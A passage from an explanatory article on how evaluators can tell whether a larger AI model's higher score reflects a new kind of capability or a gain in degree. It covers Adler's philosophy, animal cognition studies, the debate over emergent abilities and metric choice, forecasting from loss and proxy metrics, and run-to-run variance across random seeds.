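# Telling qualitative capability jumps from quantitative gains in AI evaluation

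## What counts as a new kind of capability

Newer AI systems regularly pass tests that older ones failed. The change may be a quantitative gain, meaning that the newer system has more of an ability the older one already had. Or it may be a qualitative jump, meaning that the newer system does something the older one could not do at all, or uses a new method. A test score does not separate the two, because it records only how many answers were right, not how the system reached them. The difference matters to people who write safety rules for dangerous abilities, and to forecasters, who can project steady growth forward but have little to go on when an ability has left no earlier trace. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether human minds differ qualitatively from animal minds, and several of the tests that AI evaluators use come from that argument.

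A small language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, might get 0% of a set of five-digit addition problems right, while a larger model built and trained the same way gets 90%. The set of problems is a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. The scoring rule is a metric, here the share of problems with every digit of the answer correct. "Larger" refers to scale, which can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, or the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

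Most people would say that the larger model has a new capability. They could mean three separate things by it.

Calling a capability new could mean that the score rose suddenly, but a score can jump without any change in how the system does the task. A program that needs 70 seconds for each sum scores 0% on a test that allows one minute per sum, and 100% on a chip twice as fast. The program adds exactly as it did before, and anyone who had timed it on the first chip could have predicted the jump.

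Calling a capability new could mean that nobody predicted it. Suppose a developer trains a series of increasingly large models on what it believes is English text, but the data includes some Persian, and scores on Persian questions rise by a point or two with each increase in size. The rise is gradual, and the models answer the Persian questions by the same means as the English ones. It surprises the developer only because nobody had checked the data. Whether a rise is predictable depends partly on what the forecaster knows, so better information can make it predictable.

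A new capability could also mean that the larger model produces its answers in a new way. A child who switches from adding on her fingers to adding in columns, carrying the tens, has changed her method. Her marks may still rise slowly over the term, as her teacher expected.

### Degree, kind and threshold

The philosopher Mortimer Adler distinguished differences in degree from differences in kind while asking how humans differ from other animals, in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967). Two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it. Adler's example in *Intellect* (2020), a reprint of a later chapter, is two runways, one longer than the other. Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough, and things that differ in kind may still differ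 in degree in other respects.

Adler then asked what underlies a difference in kind. In *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968), published a year after his book, Judith Economos of the RAND Corporation quotes him as calling such a difference superficial when it is "based on and explained by an underlying difference in degree", with one thing above a critical threshold and the other below it. A plainer name for this is "threshold difference". In her more formal version, x and y share a graded property P, and x has a further property Q that y lacks because the amount of P in x is above some critical value and the amount in y is below it. Adler counted this as an explanation only if the amount of P was sufficient for Q. If it was necessary but something else also had to be present, he called the difference radical.

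His example is water. Ice, liquid water and vapour behave so differently that they seem to differ in kind, yet all three are made of the same molecules and only the molecules' motion varies. The difference between ice and liquid water is therefore a threshold difference, but it is still real, since ice can hold a person's weight and liquid water can't.

A faster calculator differs from a slower one in degree. A deadline, as in the one-minute test above, turns that into a threshold difference in what each machine can finish.

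A calculator that gains memory is a harder case. Suppose it has to check whether the brackets in an expression match, so it must count how many are still open. With a fixed amount of memory, it can handle nesting down to some depth and fails beyond it, however long it runs. If its memory can grow with the length of the expression, it can handle any depth. Computer scientists call the patterns that a fixed memory can handle regular languages. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) draws on a result more than sixty years old: for an input of n symbols, a computer with less memory than log(log(n)) can recognise regular languages and nothing more complex. Counting the open brackets in an expression a billion symbols long takes only about 30 binary digits. By contrast, a standard theoretical computer that receives a second memory tape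 can solve exactly the same problems as before, even though a second tape looks much more like a new component than extra memory does.

Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that a small increase in memory can produce a qualitatively different machine. The mathematics supports this for idealised machines, because the theorem compares how fast memory grows with the input. Replacing a calculator's 30-digit counter with a 31-digit one doubles the depth it can reach but leaves it, strictly, in the same class. Extra memory also does nothing for a calculator whose program never uses it. The difference between the two calculators is therefore a threshold difference only if both already run a procedure that could use the extra memory. If the second also has a new procedure, memory alone no longer explains the difference, and the two differ in kind.

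Applying Adler's scheme to AI takes some care, because he meant "radical difference" to describe an immaterial power of thought. He admitted that he could offer no other example from nature, since he expected someone to find a difference of degree beneath any case he picked. Nobody supposes that a larger language model has an immaterial part, so evaluators can ask the more modest and useful question of whether it has an ability, or a way of producing one, that the smaller model lacks altogether. For example, a model that carries digits can do sums it has not seen, while a model that has memorised sums can memorise a million more and still fail on the next new one. This is a difference in kind in the sense that matters here, because memorising more sums never turns into carrying.

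Economos also objected that Adler's definition makes differences in kind too easy to find. Under it, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Every physical object differs in kind, even radically, from every other, because no two occupy the same position. To fix this, she restricted the properties that count. Evaluators have to do the same, because any two models will answer some question differently, and no one would call each such difference a capability.

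A difference in degree can also look like a difference in kind when the intermediate cases are missing. In *The continuity of nature*, a lecture given at the University of Chicago, Adler (1966) used the example of a rainbow with black bars laid across it. The colours still showing look like separate kinds, but removing the bars reveals a continuous spectrum. On his reading of Darwin, species likewise look separate because the varieties that once connected them died out. Developers of language models create such gaps by training only a few sizes. If one model scores 0% and the next larger one scores 90%, the scores don't show whether performance rises abruptly or gradually between those sizes.

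Adler (2007), in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, a reprinted lecture from August 1967, argued that a machine able to converse as flexibly as a person would prove that humans differ only superficially in kind. Repeated failure to build one would only make a radical difference more probable. Language models now converse freely in ordinary language, which shows at most that a physical mechanism is enough for the performance. It doesn't show whether the machine and the person produce that performance in the same way, and an evaluator comparing two models faces the same question.

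### The dispute over animal minds

Charles Darwin granted in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a wide mental gap separates people from even the cleverest animals, but he called the difference "one of degree and not of kind" (quoted in Darwin, 2009, *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*). Most comparative psychologists have since agreed with him, but Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli disagree in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). They accept that human and animal bodies and brains form a biological continuum, but argue that this continuity hides a break in how the minds work.

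Penn and colleagues place the break between human and animal minds at higher-order relational reasoning, or reasoning about relations between relations. For example, a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. The animals look nothing alike, and neither do their homes, so the similarity is entirely in the relation. Preschool children can recognize this similarity. Penn and colleagues hold that other animals learn a great deal about relations they can perceive but never reason at this higher order.

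Chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of a relational matching test. In this test, a subject that sees AA has to choose BB over CD, and a subject that sees EF has to choose GH over JJ. Penn and colleagues argue that passing doesn't show a grasp of sameness or difference, because a subject can pass by judging how varied each display looks and choosing the one with similar variety to the sample.

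An experiment by the primatologist Joël Fagot and colleagues in 2001 supports them. Two baboons and two people learned to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different, and both species carried the skill over to new icons. Then the experimenters cut the sample from 16 icons to 2. This hardly affected the people. The baboons still succeeded when the icons were the same but fell to chance when they were different. Shannon's entropy, a standard measure of variety, accounts for this result. Identical icons have an entropy of zero however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, but two different icons have only 1 bit, which is much harder to tell from zero. Before the cut, the baboons and the people had both passed the test, evidently by different methods. Four subjects are very few, though other researchers have found that pigeons and baboons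 also do better with 16 items than with 2 on the simpler task of telling same from different.

Cantlon and Piantadosi defend Darwin's side with a theory of how a difference of degree could look like a difference of kind. They argue that humans are set apart by a general increase in information capacity, the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. They point to differences on tasks that aren't specially human, such as picking the odd object out of three to find food. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy on this task and chimpanzees 2,208, while six-year-old children needed 96 on average.

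How much a learner can hold in mind affects what kinds of thinking it can do, because some patterns do not exist in small samples. Nobody can see the repetition in ABAB from AB or ABA, because it takes four items. An analogy also needs four, two for each relation, so an animal that can hold only three in mind will never find one, whatever its other abilities. Cantlon and Piantadosi added a computer model that looks for the shortest rule that generates a sequence. For very short sequences, no rule is shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner does best to memorise. Once the learner can hold more than four or five items, shorter rules exist that it can use to continue the pattern, so the increase in capacity changes its method from memorising to using rules.

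This brings the two camps closer than their papers' titles suggest. Penn and colleagues describe the break as a difference in how closely human and animal minds approximate a physical symbol system, an idealised device that manipulates symbols by rule. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that different species solve the same task in different ways. The camps still disagree about whether more capacity alone would be "sufficient", in Adler's word, to turn an animal's method into a human one. The simplest capacity theory has trouble explaining the baboon results, because the animals did worse with two icons than with sixteen, even though two are less to hold in mind. A defender could answer that limited capacity had pushed the baboons towards the variety shortcut during training. Settling the question would require varying capacity while holding everything else constant, and Cantlon and Piantadosi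 concede that capacity is difficult even to measure. AI researchers are better placed, because they can build the same model in several sizes.

### Emergent abilities

The entry on human uniqueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the comparison of people with machines as a new comparative psychology, covering "biological and synthetic species". AI researchers came to the question through physics. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) began from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different" and the general idea that quantitative changes in a system can lead to qualitative changes in its behaviour. They then gave a narrower definition, calling an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would miss it. On a graph of score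 against scale, the line stays near random guessing and then climbs well above it.

Defining an emergent ability as a sudden rise in performance that forecasts missed covers two of the meanings of "new capability". The definition leaves out how the model produces its answers, so an emergent ability in this sense could be a difference in kind or a gradual improvement that crossed a threshold. Some critics have since argued that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric, while others would reserve the word "emergent" for models whose internal organisation has changed.

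Addition was among the first examples of an ability that appears only in larger models. In the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI released in 2020, three-digit addition and subtraction appeared at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions only at 175 billion. These thresholds depend on how scale is measured, whether by parameters or by training computation. On a broad test of school and professional knowledge, DeepMind's Gopher model scored above chance at 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla model at 70 billion, after about the same amount of training computation. Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and may fall as training data improve.

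The best example of a failed forecast in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, which processes text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without this redesign, so more scale was enough. We cannot tell from its score whether the larger PaLM model also acquired a new method of comparing meanings.

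The word "present" in the definition is also ambiguous. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does under particular test conditions. A bonobo that Cantlon and Piantadosi discuss produced utterances averaging little more than one word, yet carried out much longer spoken requests, so a test of his speech alone would have missed much of what he understood. Wei and colleagues measured performance, and their survey includes a case in which it depended heavily on the conditions. Training models to write out their intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, less than a four-thousandth of the number GPT-3 had needed for four- and five-digit addition.

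## Changing the metric

When a larger model's score jumps, an evaluator can re-mark every model's existing answers by a different rule, without training or rerunning any model. Usually the original metric gave full marks or none, and the new one gives partial credit. If scores now climb steadily with scale, the jump came from the marking, but if it remains, the evaluator has to look for its cause in the models.

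In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) applied this test to the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They argued that the models had improved smoothly and that the reported jumps came mainly from the researchers' choice of metric.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on the token that actually follows is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls smoothly as models grow. It roughly follows a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss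 by the same fraction. For a model with N parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues write this as

loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The exact formula is only an illustration, and their argument needs no more than a loss that falls smoothly. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability that the model gets one token right:

p = exp(−loss)

Suppose the correct answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match, which gives full marks to a perfect answer and none to any other. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of full marks is p^L. A less strict metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. If we ignore insertions and deletions, its average is L(1−p), which falls linearly as p rises. For answers ten tokens long, the two metrics compare as follows.

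| Loss per token | Chance that one token is right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If a family of models halves its loss with every tenfold increase in size, the first three rows correspond roughly to three successive sizes, and the two sizes below them would give perfect answers about 1% and 0.01% of the time. The exact-match score rises from almost zero to 60% across the five sizes, with most of the rise in the last three. The average number of wrong tokens per answer falls from about 6 to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5.

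The exact-match formula assumes that errors are independent. The edit-distance formula doesn't need that assumption, because the average number of errors is the same however they are distributed. Suppose a model gets 90% of its tokens right on ten-token sums. If its errors are independent, 35% of its answers will be perfect. If it fails completely on one sum in ten and never errs on the others, 90% will be perfect. If it makes exactly one mistake in every answer, none will be. Real errors do cluster (a missed carry can spoil several digits of a sum), and Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. They keep it because the curves it produces look like the published ones. An evaluator should still compare p^L with the real exact-match score, since two models with the same success rate per token but different numbers of perfect answers make different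 kinds of mistakes.

Short tests make the effect worse. The smallest difference a test can register, called its resolution, is one divided by the number of questions, so the lowest score above zero on a 50-question test is 2%. A model that gets each token right 40% of the time gets a five-token answer fully right about 1% of the time. It has a 60% chance of scoring zero on 50 such questions, but would get about 100 right out of 10,000. An evaluator who sees only the zero may conclude that the model lacks the ability.

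The derivation is weakest at its first step, because the power law describes the average loss over general text, most of which has nothing to do with arithmetic. The loss on the digits of a sum might fall just as smoothly, or it might drop suddenly at some model size without changing the average much. Algebra alone can't show which happens, so Schaeffer and colleagues examined the models' outputs.

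### Rescoring the published jumps

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to outside users, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two worked examples. Under exact match, scores on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. Scoring the same answers by edit distance showed steady improvement from each size to the next.

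They then went back to exact match and generated more test questions. Every model now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is better evidence than the rescoring because the metric had not changed. The smaller models were sometimes producing complete, correct answers, but the earlier tests had too few questions to detect them. They tested only four model sizes, though, so a jump between two of them would be hard to see.

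For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published scores from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides the total rise in performance by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes, so that a curve with one large step scores high. Of the 39 metrics in use, at most five showed signs of emergence. They also checked a list of emergent abilities compiled by hand by Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench entries on that list used either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives a mark if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

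The 92% would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the benchmark often scores a task in several ways, so a real jump should have appeared under the other metrics too. They also warn that at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families produce tens of thousands of curves, and a few will jump by chance.

Multiple-choice grade can jump even when an answer is a single token. On a question with two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 49% to 51% goes from no marks to full marks. The Brier score instead adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). Lower is better, and here the score moves only from 0.52 to 0.48. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this metric on LaMDA, a family of Google models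 whose BIG-Bench outputs were public, and found that the jumps LaMDA had shown under multiple-choice grade disappeared under the Brier score.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed small photographs and rebuilt them, and the error in the rebuilt pictures shrank smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers defined "reconstruction ability" as the share of pictures with an error below a fixed cut-off, and at certain cut-offs the ability appeared abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also showed a jump when credit required several correct classifications in a row. These demonstrations prove that a metric alone can create a jump, but not that one created any particular jump in a language model, and the researchers say they do not rule out real emergent abilities.

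### Tipping points that survived rescoring

A year later, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University found jumps that did not go away. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of model size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for longer or large and trained more briefly.

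On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. Two of the four were sets of exam questions, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. MMLU is the test of school and professional knowledge on which Gopher and Chinchilla had beaten chance. The other two were English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems.

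Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. Real improvement began at the same loss as before on both metrics. Test resolution can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU, because the test has 14,042 questions and a model that guesses almost always scores within a percentage point of 25%. The question format doesn't explain it either, since a reading test with a similar format showed steady improvement from the start. Du and colleagues suspect the four sets were harder.

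The Brier score had already been falling before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues explain that this early fall was not progress on the task. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always answers A with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always assigns each letter a 25% probability has a score of 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore means only that the model has stopped guessing confidently, and only scores below 0.75 count as success on the task.

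Du and colleagues also applied this to the LaMDA result. They suspect, from the size of the numbers, that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, chance on the four tasks lay between 0.16 and 0.25, and only the largest LaMDA model did better, so the jump that the Brier score had seemed to remove was still there. The objection depends on this guess, but the general point about chance levels is sound. Before calling a continuous curve smooth, an evaluator needs to mark on it the score of a model that ignores the question.

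The two groups also disagree about which continuous quantity measures the ability. Other researchers had found that, on almost every BIG-Bench task, the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly with training. Du and colleagues object that the probability of wrong answers can also rise. A model that learns to answer questions about capitals with the name of a city will give more probability to both Paris and Lyon when asked for the capital of France, without getting better at choosing between them.

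Schaeffer soon published evidence for much the same view with different co-authors. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on individual questions correlated with the amount of training computation, across five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the raw log-probability of the correct answer. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the answer options lowered that share to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the share again.

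Multiple-choice accuracy depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options, as well as how much it gives the correct one. A model that gives 40% to the correct one of four options gets the question right if it spreads the other 60% evenly, but wrong if it gives more than 40% to a single wrong option. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these effects out, so a continuous metric can remove the sudden step from a graph and still leave accuracy hard to predict.

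In Du and colleagues' results, scores start to climb at a tipping point, when the loss falls below 2.2, but they climb gradually. This is good evidence that an ability can appear without warning, but weaker evidence that it appears suddenly. A forecaster who had only models with losses above 2.2 would have found no trend in their MMLU scores to extrapolate. The evidence from the maths problems is weaker still, because Du and colleagues scored them only by exact match, and p^L could produce the same flat start.

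### Which metric to believe

For many uses, a partly correct answer is useless. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits of the account number right does not reach its recipient, and a program with one wrong character may not run. The newsletter AI Snake Oil made a similar criticism of forecasts based on loss, arguing that users hardly care how well a model predicts the next word and care a great deal about which new things it can do. In cases like the bank transfer, exact match measures what the user needs, so a jump under exact match is a real change in what the model is good for. If the jump disappears under edit distance, it was a threshold difference, which is as real as the difference between ice and water, so "mirage" is a misleading word for it.

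The EA Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no metric is neutral. It suggests that perhaps only the last fraction of a percent of reliability matters for an autopilot, while even a low success rate could be transformative in scientific discovery. A ten-point gain on a benchmark may be small in one task and enormous in another. Scores can usually rank two models, but they seldom show how much more capable one is than the other.

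The essay's main example is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes was larger than all previous progress combined, but it amounted to about 1.3 doublings. On METR's tests, the horizon doubles with roughly every six points of raw score, so the same update added about eight points on a test out of 100. The essay also applies the p^L argument to long tasks. If a task needs n steps in a row, the chance of success is about the chance of completing one step raised to the power n, so small gains in reliability per step become large gains on long tasks.

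Rescoring also leaves open whether the larger model uses a new method, because a smooth curve can hide a change of method in two ways. First, the partial credit may come from a different skill. A model that only estimates sums will often get the first digit right, and a larger model that carries will get them all right, but under edit distance the second looks like a better version of the first. Second, averaging can hide abrupt changes. Suppose that each larger model carries digits on a slightly greater share of sums and recites memorised answers on the rest. The switch is abrupt on any one sum, but the average over a thousand sums rises smoothly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth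 of the computation, though results on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

A sharp curve is no better as evidence of a new method, since the photograph networks jumped wherever the experimenters had put the cut-off.

### Forecasting scores from smooth quantities

Since 2025, much of this research has focused on the more practical problem of whether some smooth quantity, measured on small or half-trained models, can forecast the task scores of larger ones. Early results with loss were discouraging. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. They also cite later work in which some breakthroughs stayed "stubbornly emergent"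 whatever the metric.

Small changes in set-up changed the results. One test of common sense produced an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, and the two studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. The literature reviews in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) agree that a careful choice of metric makes scores more regular but not reliably predictable.

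Part of the difficulty is that average loss counts every token equally, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out, although only some matter for a given task. Models trained with equal computation on different data also score differently. Loss is a much better guide to ability when the training data stay the same, and according to *Small-Scale Experiments* the match between the two then holds even across different model designs.

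Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, had more success by leaving loss out. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and looked for a curve linking training computation directly to accuracy on 12 benchmarks. The one they chose was

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

where C is the amount of computation and A and α are positive constants that differ between benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that chance counted as zero. Fitted to the cheaper runs, the curve predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times more computation to within about two percentage points on average. The usual method, which predicts loss from computation and then accuracy from loss, had about three times the error in their comparison, because mistakes in the first step grew in the second.

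Krajewski and colleagues chose the formula because it fitted their data, and they offer no theory for it, but it has the same form as the 2023 derivation. If accuracy is p^L and p is exp(−loss), then the negative logarithm of accuracy is L times the loss, which is a constant times a power law in scale. Accuracy that follows such a law starts almost flat, rises steeply and then levels off. A forecaster who knows the two constants can predict the steep rise.

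Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants using only models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They report that forecasts become reliable only beyond a certain amount of computation, which differs from task to task. Their method can predict how much an ability will grow once models show it, but can't yet predict when an ability that no model shows will first appear.

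Detecting progress before that point requires a metric that can improve while models still fail. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give the model a worked solution by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model, and check at each token how well the model predicts what the expert wrote next. A model that cannot solve the problem alone may still give high probability to the crucial step once it has read the steps before it. The researchers built 80 such measures, for example how often the expert's token is among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on rare words or on points where the model is uncertain.

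Patel and colleagues tested the forecasts on versions of OLMo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model, saved in the first 80,000 steps of its training. From these they predicted the model's accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The new measures had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for computation. But they gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on one set of easy science questions loss was almost exactly right while the new measure missed by five points. All ten benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the results came from one model's training run. Patel and colleagues have not yet shown that the method can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems, where small models score nothing and a forecaster most needs another signal.

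## Repeating the training run

A graph of score against scale usually shows one model at each size, and each model's score depends partly on chance. Before training starts, a computer fills the model's parameters with random numbers and shuffles the training text. A number called a seed fixes these choices. By changing only the seed, a researcher can train many copies with the same design, size and training data and see how their scores are distributed. If the scores are spread around a single average, a large jump between two sizes is probably due to size. If they form two clusters with few copies in between (a bimodal distribution), a jump may mean only that the smaller model landed in the low cluster and the larger one in the high cluster.

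### One skill, two clusters

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then used 40-digit sums to test whether the models had learned a procedure that works on longer numbers. The models wrote the units digit first and received hints marking each digit's position, which earlier research had found to help. The researchers varied model size by changing the number of layers (successive stages of processing) and, separately, the number of attention heads in each layer (the parts that carry information between tokens). They trained 200 copies at each size. At many sizes, the copies split into a high-scoring cluster and a low-scoring one.

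They trained another 250 copies per size to count upwards from one number to another, and drew a separate curve for each seed, as a researcher with one model per size would. In the two most extreme cases, one curve rose almost straight with scale, while the other stayed flat and then jumped, although the data and settings were identical. The seeds themselves don't explain the difference, because the same seed produces unrelated starting points at different sizes, so each curve is in effect a series of separate random draws, one per size.

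A made-up example shows how such draws produce a jump. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 80%. The average score over many runs climbs fairly evenly, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 56% and 73%. A researcher who trains one model per size is most likely to see 5%, 5%, 90% and 90%. There is also a 12% chance that the run at the second size succeeds and the run at the third fails, which would look as if the larger model had lost the skill.

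The addition results followed this pattern, with the most common score rising sharply at a certain size while the average rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues then counted every run above 20% accuracy as a success. The share of successful runs and their average score both grew gradually, except between two and three layers.

That exception marks what they call the minimum capacity for the task. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and formed a cluster separate from the failures from the start, rather than gradually moving away from them. On the counting task, one-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never succeeded on longer sequences, however wide the models were. Most runs did not succeed until the models were well above the minimum, so a researcher who trained only one model per size would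 probably have placed the threshold too high.

On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the models grew wider. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

### Checking that the clusters are real

Exact match could have created the two clusters, just as it can create a jump. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the addition runs by the loss on the worst token of each answer:

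error = average over all test sums of (the highest loss on any token in the answer)

The runs still fell into two clusters on this measure, which tracks the same failures as exact match but has no cut-off and falls continuously as the weakest digit improves. An average over all the digits would have hidden the failures, because most digits are right even in a wrong answer.

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would have cost too much, so for a more realistic case the researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, and replaced only the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then resumed training on a mixture of news text and MMLU exam questions, with 80 different random replacements for each mixture. For the model with 500 million parameters, the results depended on the share of exam questions:

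- At 5%, most runs scored close to zero.
- At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another reached 25% or more.
- Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or better.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or better consistently on the 10% mixture that had split the smaller one.

Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test to check whether the two clusters were more than an accident of sampling. The test finds the single-peaked distribution that best fits the scores and measures the largest gap between it and the actual distribution. For the smaller Qwen model on the 10% mixture, scored by loss, a single-peaked distribution would produce a gap as large as the one observed less than once in a thousand tries (p < 0.001). The loss on ordinary training text formed one smooth peak across 80 runs, so the low cluster was not just a batch of badly trained models.

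The Qwen clusters are weaker evidence about knowledge. A model that scores near zero is far below chance because it fails to give valid answers. The runs differed mainly in whether the model had relearned the multiple-choice format, and the original model had known both the format and much of the subject matter.

### What is new in a successful run

In these experiments, each run either has the skill or lacks it, so a jump between two individual models can be real. But the probability that a run acquires the skill changes gradually with scale, so the skill need not appear at a particular size. Scale above the minimum is not "sufficient" in Adler's sense, because two models of equal size, trained on the same data, can differ in whether they have the skill depending on their random starting points.

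The clusters support a sudden rise in score better than the other two meanings of a new capability, and only for individual models. Because of the clusters, Zhao and colleagues recommend separately forecasting the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

Two clusters of addition scores don't show whether the successful runs use a new method, but a grammar experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing this. Small models learned to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. Every question in the training data fitted two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different questions for the test sentences. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't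 my unicorn who sing does move?"

With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100% on the test and some scored 0%. The models that scored 0% applied the wrong rule every time. The two clusters therefore differ in kind, because their models follow different rules, although the models in both are the same size. With three layers, the runs formed a single cluster around 70%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the models being too small to apply either rule consistently. An evaluator who saw only the average scores could not have told models that each mix their answers from models that each follow one rule.

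Clusters can also come from timing. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. This jump came at different points in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models had not made the jump by the end of training, but all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes.

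If every run makes the same quick transition at a random time, scores taken at a single point in training will form a low cluster and a high cluster, with few runs in between. The low cluster may then include runs that would have caught up with more training. Zhao and colleagues trained their addition models until the models stopped improving on the training lengths, which makes this explanation less likely in their case but doesn't rule it out. Baherwani and colleagues studied only elementary skills in models below a billion parameters, so the timing of more complex skills remains unknown.

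### Stages in children

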